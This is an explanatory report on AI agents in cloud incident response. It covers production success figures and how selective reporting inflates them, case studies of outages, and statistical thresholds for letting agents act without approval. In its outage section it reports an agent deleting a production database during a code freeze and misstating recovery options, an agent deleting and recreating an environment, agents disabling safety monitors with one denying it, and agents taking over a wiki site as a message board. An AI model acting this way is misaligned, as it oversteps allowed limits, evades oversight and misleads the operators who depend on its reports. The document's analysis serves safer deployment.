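Before adopting KRCA, engineers at Kuaishou took an average of 52 minutes to find a root cause. Afterwards they took 11.8 minutes, 77.3% less. The first figure covers failures from 2024 to October 2025, and the second covers those in the following six months. There was no control group, so better monitoring, easier failures or more experienced staff could explain part of the drop.

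Finding the cause sooner does not necessarily restore service sooner. In a randomised trial at Google, engineers who saw a suggested cause took 10% less time to restore service than those who did not. The KRCA and Google results measure different things, and Google's has the stronger design, though KRCA may well give better advice.

Jiang and colleagues also estimate how much money KRCA saved in one incident. A crash in a storage service cut off a recommendation service, costing an estimated $5,200 a minute in lost sales. Diagnosis took about 5 minutes, compared with a typical 30 minutes for similar failures, so they put the savings at more than $130,000 (25 × $5,200). This assumes that the outage would have lasted until engineers found the cause. Engineers who mitigate first, as Google recommends, might have restored service well before then.

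### XiHe and DualLane

According to Balasubramanian, XiHe assisted with over 3,000 incidents on a global cloud network in 12 months. Its accuracy was 94.6%, and 95.1% of its users were satisfied. Of the five agents' incident counts that cover a stated period, XiHe's is the largest. XiHe was more accurate than KRCA, yet it reduced the time to find the cause by only a quarter. The two teams may define accuracy differently, and a team that already finds causes quickly has less time to save.

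DualLane helps engineers at Alibaba Cloud's virtual-machine service. It handles frequent requests with plans validated in advance. It scored 96.5% in offline tests, and its median plan took 4.2 seconds to run. After more than a year in use, its rate of "agent-induced errors" was 7.1%.

Balasubramanian calls this last figure the "agent error rate" in a table but doesn't define it. It most likely means the share of requests that failed because of something the agent did, such as choosing the wrong tool or making a bad plan, rather than because a data source was down. The 7.1% would then include wrong database queries as well as harmful restarts, so it would not be the share of incidents that DualLane made worse. The rate is about twice the 3.5% found in the offline tests, which would fit a drop in performance from test to production if the two measures are comparable.

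These figures need some caution because Balasubramanian, working alone with help from a language model, took them from the papers' abstracts. For example, the mapping study lists KRCA's 88% and 79% under production use, but both come from the offline test. XiHe's 94.6% might also come from an offline test.

The study also includes OncallX, which a video service used for two months. It responded to engineers in 21 seconds on average and took 4 seconds to triage a problem. Without an accuracy figure, these times don't show whether OncallX helped.

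### Why production figures exceed test scores

Several operators report success rates between 80% and 95%, higher than the results on some benchmarks. The best model passed about 64% of trials in Incident-Arena, and every method repaired less than 3% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. Production results can also be lower than benchmark scores. Some agents have a perfect score on SREGym-Lite's 17 faults, while Diviner's operators found that it named the exact root cause in only 45% of the investigations they scored. Diagnosis tools from before language models also tended to score lower in production. Balasubramanian contrasts accuracy of around 90% on test systems with a 2021 tool at Alibaba, which included the right cause among its top three answers in 68% of production cases.

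Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of incidents. Test designers deliberately include hard and unfamiliar faults, while an operator can send those to people. Microsoft's intake agent rejects incidents it classifies as beyond the system's abilities, and other checks hand incidents to people if they look new or the agents' confidence is low. If the 90% excludes these incidents, handing them off raises the score.

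The agents also have less to work out than those in SREGym, which have to devise a repair. With a proven playbook and a short list of permitted actions, an agent mainly has to recognise which procedure fits. Malik measures the time saved relative to engineers, so the results don't show how many of the same incidents an ordinary script could have resolved, or what the language models add to the playbooks.

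Operators can also build better tools for their own systems than a general agent gets in a public test. In an experiment by de Castro and colleagues, which Balasubramanian describes, access to tools raised agents' average success at repairing a 5G phone network's core software from 10.9% to 61.1%. An agent with tools that point it to the right dashboard and to similar past incidents has a real advantage, so this part of the difference between production and public test results reflects better performance.

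Lenient grading can raise the reported figures without any improvement in the agent. Many repairs in Incident-Arena restored service but failed later checks on durability and side effects. Microsoft's system watches for a relapse, which is a stricter standard than a cleared alert, but how long it watches and how many faults returned later are not reported. KRCA only has to name a service and one of nine types of failure, so an answer of "checkout" and "dependency failure" could count as correct even if an engineer still had to find out which dependency had failed and why.

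Finally, the people who report the results usually built the agent. They have little reason to write a paper about an agent that did badly, and they can choose the period and the measure when they report on one that did well. Balasubramanian found 88 studies of agents for cloud operations and classed nine as production deployments, based on their abstracts. Balasubramanian cautions that operators' reports of production use all came from the organisations that built the agents, that nobody has independently replicated the results, and that the results share no common benchmark.

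### What operators can fairly reply

Limiting an agent to suitable incidents is also good safety practice. An agent that reliably handles the routine third of a company's incidents saves engineers many interrupted nights, and nobody would want it to attempt the rest just to make its score more representative. The selection is a problem only when a reader takes the result as a measure of performance on all incidents.

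Operators can also argue that public tests are unrealistic. The test applications have a few dozen services, and the agents being tested often lack the runbooks and incident history that any new engineer would receive. Jiang and colleagues tested general-purpose agents on Kuaishou's harder failures, in which more than 100 services behaved abnormally, and the agents often ran out of room for the data or crashed before they could answer. A general-purpose agent's low score is therefore a poor guide to what a company can achieve with a system designed around its own services.

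Companies can reasonably keep raw incident records confidential, because the records can reveal how their systems fit together and where they are weak. Kuaishou cites security and compliance for not releasing KRCA's dataset. Confidentiality doesn't justify leaving out totals, since an attacker would learn very little from the number of repairs Microsoft's agent reversed. Balasubramanian notes that the team behind LatentScope, a diagnosis tool in use at eBay, published both code and data. A company that can't do the same could let an outside reviewer regrade a random sample of incidents on its premises.

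### What a credible report would include

Suppose the shop's agent has worked for a year on the incident types the shop allows it to handle, and the shop publishes this record:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,200 |
| Eligible for the agent | 400 |
| Agent handed over without acting | 40 |
| Agent acted alone | 360 |
| Repair reversed | 16 |
| Same fault returned within a week | 24 |
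| Repair lasted | 320 |

The shop could truthfully advertise any of four success rates, and readers would need the whole table to tell that they describe the same agent. The agent restored service, at least temporarily, in 344 of the 360 incidents in which it acted, or 96%. Those 344 incidents were 86% of the eligible ones. Counting only repairs that lasted, the agent resolved 80% of eligible incidents and 27% of all incidents.

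The number of eligible incidents should include every incident that matched the rules when the alert fired, even if the agent later declined it. Otherwise, the operator could raise the success rate by excluding incident types that had gone badly. Operators should report repair times for handovers separately, because an agent that investigates for 20 minutes before calling an engineer may have prolonged the outage by that much.

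Operators should include reversals that engineers made by hand, and should state how long they waited for a fault to return. A week is long enough to catch a leak that fills memory in two days, but not a certificate that expires a month later. Operators that previously used ordinary scripts for some of these incidents should also report the scripts' success rate.

Operators should define harm and count harmful repairs separately. The count should include failed repairs that interrupted service for customers, even if the agent then reversed them, and repairs that caused damage without raising an alert, such as deleted records or a missing security patch. Suppose 3 of the shop's 360 repairs did harm, and one of them took down the payment page for an hour. A harm rate of 0.8% would look small beside the success rates, so the shop should describe each case and its consequences.

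## Outages caused by agents and by earlier automation

Accounts of individual outages can show step by step how a harmful action gets past an operator's checks, which success rates reveal little about. Two of the best-documented outages, at Facebook in 2021 and AWS in 2025, involved ordinary automation with no language model. In the more recent cases, the agents were mostly writing code or giving advice, not resolving incidents. An incident-resolving agent would depend on many of the same permissions and checks.

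### Facebook's audit tool, October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected every data centre. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

A second piece of automation then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that give out its network addresses. When one of these servers can't reach the data centres, its software treats this as a sign of a bad connection and stops announcing the server to the rest of the internet. That works well when one site has a fault, because other sites can answer instead. This time every site lost contact at once and stopped announcing its DNS servers, so nobody could find Facebook's servers.

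Engineers couldn't connect remotely because the normal and backup networks were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools didn't work without DNS. They had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then brought services back gradually because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook credits the smooth restart to its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the backbone, but said it would look for ways to do so.

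The command could affect the whole backbone, and Facebook's account mentions only one check on it, an audit tool. Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, but the company would not add to its published account, so the exact command and bug are not public.

An operator should therefore classify a command by what it can do, even if its purpose is only to measure something. An agent that depends on the network it is repairing may also lose its telemetry and tools during an outage. Engineers may be unable to halt the agent if their emergency stop depends on the same network.

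### AWS's competing updates, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. In the Northern Virginia region, a program called the Planner writes plans for spreading DynamoDB's traffic across its servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans to the DNS records, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

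On the night of October 19, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in the DNS record |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | Idle | 99 |
| Still working through other addresses | Applies plan 180 | 180 |
| Applies plan 100 | Starts to delete very old plans | 100 |
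| Moves on | Deletes plan 100 | None |

With the record empty, programs could no longer find the database. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The recovery set off further failures. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, had to reconnect to many of them. The attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded, much as in the metastable failures in SREGym. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managing machines.

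Later, new virtual machines entered service before they had received their network settings. Health checks on the load balancers, which distribute traffic, alternated between passing and failing, and automation removed healthy capacity. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic failover. The whole event lasted about 14½ hours. Among other effects, some callers to companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

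AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. An agent that reads a cluster's state and then reasons for several minutes has the same problem. Checking again just before the action, as ARBITER does, shortens the gap between check and action. Closing the gap requires combining the check and the change into a single step that fails if the record no longer matches what the agent read.

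### A deleted database at Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, tried Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment. The agent's job was to write software, not to resolve incidents. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent was working in development but had access to production, and it deleted data from the live production database anyway.

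According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollbacks as covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. After a harmful action, an operator should therefore check the recovery options independently.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

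Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he said Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The company also improved its rollback systems and worked on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

### Two disputed cases at Amazon

#### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

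An AWS outage in December 2025 is the agent case closest to incident resolution. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, to make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire reports both their account and Amazon's reply. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, but it is unclear from the accounts what issue Kiro was working on.

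Amazon acknowledges the outage but disputes its scale and cause. It says the outage affected a single service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said Kiro requests authorization before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

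If the Financial Times's sources are right, the role and the agent both contributed to the outage, because the role allowed the deletion and Kiro chose it. An engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair, so the public evidence doesn't establish that Kiro's involvement was a "coincidence". Outsiders can't settle the question because AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

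#### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an outage that month with the same symptoms, during which more than 22,000 users reported problems. Amazon attributed that outage to a software deployment.

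Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes an earlier version of Amazon's statement, in which the company called the tool an agent. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. The statement doesn't identify the incident, so it is unclear how much harm the advice did.

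Internal documents suggest that Amazon's managers were more worried about AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the later version did not. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

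Amazon then tightened its controls on code changes, although reports differ on the details. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme to add "controlled friction" to changes in roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule for engineers who use AI tools. The programme and the denial are compatible if the new controls apply to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

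This case also shows that an agent with read-only access can contribute to an outage. The harm its advice can cause depends on what the engineer who follows it has permission to change.

### Weakened monitoring at OpenAI, October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes both as internal coding jobs, and neither agent was resolving an incident in a live service.

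On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat app, and it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off the alerts. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a program's monitoring while migrating the program, to match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

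The harm was a gap in oversight, and the reports mention no outage. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. It is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade it.

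The same mistake can happen at many points in incident work. An engineer might tell the shop's agent to silence duplicate alerts during a repair, and the agent might also silence the alert that would have revealed that the repair had failed. The shop could avoid this by letting the agent change monitoring only through requests that each name one alert and an end time.

### The outages of November 2026

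*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine organisations or services that had outages between November 12 and 17, including Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The reported link to AI is indirect. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) explains that technology teams are rushing to patch security flaws that AI has found, and that some of the patches cause failures. Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that such patching caused the outages, but Hochstein found explicit reporting of this only for the NSA's outage. These cases are evidence about the risks of hurried changes, not about failures by operations agents.

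### Which checks would probably have caught the failures

The table's judgement of each case is based on accounts that leave out many details. The fault-injection column includes tests with a planted hazard. A scope limit is any enforced limit on what a program or agent can change.

| Case | Replay | Fault injection | Scope limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Uncertain |
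| AWS, DynamoDB | Unlikely | Only with the right delay | Likely | Impractical |
| Replit | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely | Likely, if enforced |
| Kiro | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely | Likely |
| Amazon's wiki advice | Possible | Possible | Would reduce the harm | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | Possible | Likely | Very likely | Uncertain |

Replay does poorly because most of these failures came from what a command did to a live system. The wiki advice is an exception, because a replay that included the outdated page could have shown the tool repeating the page's contents as fact. OpenAI could also replay the start of its two coding jobs to see whether a new model makes the same choice.

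Fault injection reveals a flaw only if testers think of a fault that triggers it. At Facebook, they could have sent the audit tool a dangerous command on a test network to see whether the tool blocked it. At AWS, a test that stopped one Enactor would probably have passed, because the system was built to survive that. Testers would have had to slow one Enactor while another applied a newer plan and began deleting old plans.

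Scope limits look best in the table, partly because the missing limit is easy to name in hindsight. A development agent with no access to production could not have deleted Lemkin's data. In the DynamoDB outage, software could have blocked the deletion of any plan still in use. But limits can fail, as they did with the faulty audit tool and Kiro's misconfigured role. The shop should test its limits by attempting forbidden actions with the agent's own credentials.

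How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer sees. A request to delete production data during a code freeze would stand out, but the removal of a monitor might be only a few lines in a large migration. Even the obvious request might still be approved, since the testers in Anthropic's approval study missed most of the dangerous commands. Nobody could approve each of DynamoDB's automatic updates, because the service maintains hundreds of thousands of records. In the wiki incident, a person already had the chance to reject the advice, but the engineer followed it.

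### From an outage review to a test and a rule

After an outage, the operator reviews what happened and what would have prevented it. The operator can turn those findings into a test, which shows whether the system or agent still makes the mistake, and a rule, which limits the damage if it does. In response to the DynamoDB outage, AWS is building tests of the EC2 recovery process that collapsed and limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also plans to slow incoming work as the queue grows.

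OpenAI has used the same approach for an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a long-running model saw failures that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

Suppose a stuck setting causes errors in the shop's checkout service, and the agent deletes and recreates the whole environment when correcting the setting would have been enough. After the review, the shop could take these steps:

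1. Recreate the stuck setting on a test cluster, with the same alerts and permissions the agent had.
2. Define a pass. Checkout must recover with nothing deleted, or the agent must hand over to a person.
3. Confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that the old version of the agent sometimes fails.
4. Add variants with other services and settings, so that an agent can't pass by remembering one case.
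5. Remove the agent's permission to delete environments, and confirm that a deletion attempt now fails.

One run of the test is not enough. If the old version deletes the environment in 20% of runs, it has about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of passing 14 runs in a row, so 14 clean runs by a new version are reasonable evidence that it is better.

The shop should run the test with the new rule in place to see whether the agent finds another repair or hands the incident over when it can't delete. It should also run the test without the rule, on an isolated cluster, to see whether the agent still chooses deletion, because someone could later misconfigure the role.

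New rules can also delay or prevent good repairs. AWS's limit on removing capacity could keep faulty servers in use during a real large-scale failure. Facebook found that its own security measures slowed its recovery, though it considered the added security worth the delay. The shop should therefore test each new rule against past incidents that the agent handled well, to see whether the rule would have blocked a good repair.

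Amazon says it updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident, which began with an outdated page. This is a weaker response than a test or an enforced rule, because it helps only if engineers read the guidance and somebody keeps it current.

### What case reports cannot provide

Case reports don't give a failure rate because they omit the actions that went well. Kiro may have made a hundred or a hundred thousand changes to production before the December outage.

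They also can't show whether agents cause more outages per change than people do. Suppose agents caused 3 outages at a company in a year and engineers caused 30. If agents made 1,000 of the year's 100,000 changes, their outage rate was 0.3%, ten times the engineers' 0.03%. If agents made half of the changes, their rate was 0.006%, a tenth of the engineers' 0.06%. Even these rates could mislead if engineers kept the riskier changes for themselves.

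Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The company has released no data that would let anyone check this, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, which summarises an article in The Register.

Many incidents also go unreported. AWS commits to a public review only when an outage affects customers broadly and significantly, so it would not have to publish one for an outage as limited as the one Amazon describes at Cost Explorer. Other companies may also choose to stay silent. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to disclose for weeks that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board.

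An operator can fill part of this gap for its own agent by recording every action that a rule blocked and every repair that someone reversed, whether or not customers noticed. If the shop's new rule blocks five attempted deletions in a month, the shop learns, without another outage, that its agent repeatedly attempts a dangerous action.

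## Deciding when an agent may act without approval

Even with test results, a record of supervised repairs and reviews of past failures, an operator has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval. Google and Microsoft publish autonomy scales, but neither publishes the scores an agent needs to move up a level. Each operator therefore has to set its own thresholds, and showing that an agent meets them can take hundreds of incidents.

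### Two scales from 0 to 4

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's scale and what an agent needs to reach each level. Malik describes the scale for Microsoft's network agent.

| Level | Google | What Google requires to reach it | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | Nothing | Agent suggests, people act |
| 1 | Agent investigates and suggests | Tools that work and that people use | Agent acts after approval |
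| 2 | Agent acts after approval | Confidence that it proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out | Agent acts alone, people review afterwards |
| 3 | Agent acts alone in well-defined cases | High precision and reliability, and strong safety controls | Agent acts with no human involvement on approved incident types |
| 4 | Agent manages whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones | Ability to resolve incidents that take several steps | Agent can revise its own procedures |

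A level 2 agent at Google waits for an engineer to approve its plan, while a level 2 agent at Microsoft makes the change before an engineer reviews it. The top levels also differ, because an agent could handle unfamiliar incidents without rewriting its procedures. An agent that does rewrite them differs somewhat from the version its operator tested.

Google's AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents, so a single agent can have more than one level. Google treats level 2 as either a short stage while people learn to trust the safety checks or a fallback when a check fails.

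Malik bases promotion on five measures:

- the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly without human intervention;
- the average time to a verified resolution;
- the share of actions that were unnecessary or incorrect;
- how often the system rolls back a repair automatically;
- how often people override the agent.

To be promoted, the agent must meet the threshold on every measure for a minimum period. If too many repairs of one incident type fail within a set time, a circuit breaker automatically lowers the agent's level for that type. If failures rise across all types, a second circuit breaker can return the whole system to advice-only mode. Frequent overrides trigger a review, which may also lead to demotion.

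The first measure works poorly at the lower levels, where a person carries out or approves every repair, so no incident ends without human involvement. An operator could count correct proposals instead. None of the five measures reflects how much damage a mistake did, so an agent whose only error took down the payment page would score the same as one whose only error restarted an idle program.

### Thresholds that operators and vendors publish

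For level 3, Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against labels that experts have verified. This requirement needs a target rate to mean much, because an agent that is right in 870 of 1,000 incidents is significantly better than 80% but far below 99%.

Vendors give little more guidance on when to remove approval. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* lists six measures to collect first, including how often reviewers edit proposals and how old the evidence is when they decide. It warns against promoting a workflow after a handful of successes but gives no numbers. NeuBird's *Earned Autonomy* gives a figure, an accuracy above 94% at finding root causes, but no sample size. An agent that is right 16 times out of 17 has an accuracy of 94.1%, as does one that is right 1,600 times out of 1,700, but the first agent's true accuracy could be about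 71%. NeuBird's figure also covers only diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how often the agent's repairs work.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook on testing and running agents, discusses a practitioner's suggestion to let an agent act without approval once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. The suggestion isn't based on any measurement. Another common rule requires ten clean approvals, but Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that this number isn't derived from any level of risk.

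### Permission for one action on one type of incident

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate record for each class of action, because hundreds of successful restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace a password. Another restart can often undo a bad one, but a mistaken password change can lock out the people who need to fix it.

The type of incident matters as much as the action. Rolling back checkout is the right response to a faulty release, but it doesn't help when the payment provider is down. A permission should therefore name the action, its target and the kind of incident. Azure allows this through separate settings for each incident response plan. In a narrower example from Elastic, the agent asks to clear the pricing cache on one named machine after the logs show that stale prices are making checkout fail.

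Some actions should always require approval, even if the agent has a clean record, because a rare mistake could still permanently delete a database. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that checks agents' commands, sort actions into 33 classes and permanently require approval for 13 of them, including destructive commands, deployments and changes to access rights.

The risk of an action also depends on what else is happening. Google's risk check takes into account deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the error budget, which is how much more the service can fail before it misses its reliability target. Suppose the shop runs four copies of checkout and the agent restarts one. At night, with each copy at 40% of capacity, the other three rise to 53%. At the evening peak, with each copy at 85%, the load on the other three would reach 113% of their capacity and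 they would start failing.

A rollback can also remove good changes made since the last working version. To avoid this, Google recommends switches that turn off one piece of new code and leave the rest running.

An approval can be out of date by the time the action starts, as the slow Enactor's check was in the DynamoDB outage. If a colleague released a fix while an approved rollback waited in a queue, the rollback would remove the fix. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a method that gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and rejects any action approved under an old version. So far Shajari has tested the method only with a simulated trading system. An expiry time is a simpler safeguard. Elastic's example stops the workflow after 30 minutes and never treats a missing reply as approval.

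### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is *ε*. If incidents are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *ε* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* rule of thumb works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 20 clean incidents the exact bound is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the same figures for robot trials.

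Twenty clean incidents are too few to rule out a failure rate of 14%, but they don't show that the agent probably fails that often. Taneja and Weber make the same distinction for the rule of ten approvals. Ten clean cases leave an upper bound of 25.9% on the failure rate, but if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh case fails is only 1 in 12, or about 8%.

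To show at least 99% reliability, the operator needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which is 299. If one incident fails, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one failure:

0.99ⁿ + *n* · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires 473 incidents. The table gives the numbers for other limits.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Incidents needed with no failures | Incidents needed with one failure |
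|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

An operator with eight suitable incidents a month would need more than three years to collect 299. For rare incidents, the operator may never have enough live cases to justify removing the approval requirement, even if every one goes well.

Even a low failure rate can make a failure likely over many repairs. An agent that is 99% reliable has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 unattended repairs. The operator should therefore decide how many failures a year it can accept and use that number to calculate the maximum failure rate per repair.

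### When the count misleads

**Related incidents.** Suppose the shop counts 300 clean incidents, but they came from 60 faulty releases that each caused five. If the agent does equally well or badly on all five incidents from a release, the shop has only 60 independent cases, and the upper bound is 4.9% instead of the 1% it would be with 300. Counting each release once avoids overstating the evidence.

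Suppose nine in ten of the shop's eligible incidents are straightforward and the agent never fails on them, but it fails on half of the rest, so its true failure rate is 5%. If engineers give it only the straightforward incidents during the trial, it can complete 299 without a failure and still start failing once it acts alone. The shop should count every eligible incident in order, including those that an engineer took over.

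Approval can also skew the agent's record. If the shop counts only the proposals that engineers approved, it leaves out the bad ones they rejected. Corrections made before approval hide mistakes too. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer approves every database query but first fixes its time range or target, so the approval rate is 100%. Taneja and Weber note that such a record measures how often the agent fails with review, but the operator needs to know how often it would fail without review.

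Extending a trial after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass. Suppose the shop plans to stop after 299 incidents but extends the trial to 473 if the agent fails one. Each number is correct for a trial planned at that length, but with the extension, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time, when the shop expected at most 5%.

A counter that resets to zero after each failure is worse. In Taneja and Weber's figures, an agent that fails one time in ten needs about 202 approvals on average to reach 29 clean cases in a row. They present this as a drawback of their rule, but it also means that an agent no better than the limit will qualify if the counting goes on long enough.

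The simplest remedy is to fix the number of incidents and the permitted failures in advance. Another is to use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks of the results. *Physical AI* cites one that reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32% while still controlling the error rate. If the result falls short, the operator can also call it "inconclusive", a third verdict used in *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change. In its example, the success rate should be at least 85%, but the lower bound after 50 trials is only 78.9%, so the team needs more trials.

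The 95% confidence applies to one decision. If the shop tests 100 permissions and the agent's failure rate on each is right at the limit, the shop will wrongly grant about five. It could demand stronger evidence for each permission or start with only a few permissions.

To interpret a reported failure rate of 0%, a reader needs to know the number of cases, how they were chosen and what counted as a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published, and notes that they count different things. For example, some count repeated attempts at one task, and others count tasks with up to 30 attempts each.

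### After a change of model or system

If version 8 of the shop's agent uses a new model, its count of clean incidents starts at zero, even if version 7 had 299. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid from evidence that no longer applies. Version 7's record is still valid, but it doesn't apply to version 8, which is a different agent.

Evidence can stop applying even if the agent stays the same. If the shop moves its orders to a new database, old rollback tests no longer show what a checkout rollback would do. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test before release relies on a simplified picture of the live system, which becomes less accurate as software and hardware change. The paper recommends writing down the important assumptions and monitoring them. For the shop, one assumption might be that the previous version of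 checkout can read every new order.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) categorizes the changes that can make a permission out of date. These changes include a new model or set of instructions, new tools or access, and new helper agents. The table applies this idea to incident work.

| Change | Evidence that still helps | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Labelled incidents, cost estimates, tests of limits that ordinary code enforces | Replay, fault injection, safety tests and a period under approval |
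| New instructions, runbook or stored memory | The same | Replay with and without the change, then fault injection for the affected incidents |
| New tool or wider access | Tests of diagnosis, if the tool is only for repairs | Attempts at forbidden actions, fault injection and safety tests |
| New helper agent | Tests of the parts that stayed the same | Checks of the helper's access, then tests of the whole system |
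| Change to checkout or its database | Results for unrelated services | Rollback, undo and durability tests for checkout |

Limits in ordinary code are the most durable evidence, because a rule that blocks database deletions works the same way whichever model makes the request. Google gives this as a reason for keeping its actuation layer separate from the agent. The shop should still rerun its tests of forbidden actions after a model update, since a more capable model may find a way around the rule that the old one never tried.

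The shop can also use version 7's live record to check how well replay scores predicted its performance in production. If they predicted it well, the shop has some reason to trust replay as a guide to version 8. If they didn't, version 8 needs a longer period under approval.

Repeating everything after each small edit would discourage useful updates. Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission list in advance the kinds of change that leave it in force, and that any other change suspend it. The shop might keep its permission in force after a correction to the wording of the agent's reports, but not after a change of model. Zhang and Zhang also set an outer limit on the agent's freedom that no track record can raise. Within that limit, the agent can lose freedom at any time but must meet set conditions to gain more. If the agent produces the evidence for meeting those conditions, for example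 by reporting its own success rate, they treat the outer limit as the only security guarantee. Any increase in freedom should therefore be based on measurements that the agent can't alter.

### A worked decision: rolling back a faulty checkout image

Suppose the shop wants its agent to roll back faulty checkout releases without waiting for an engineer. The figures in this example are invented.

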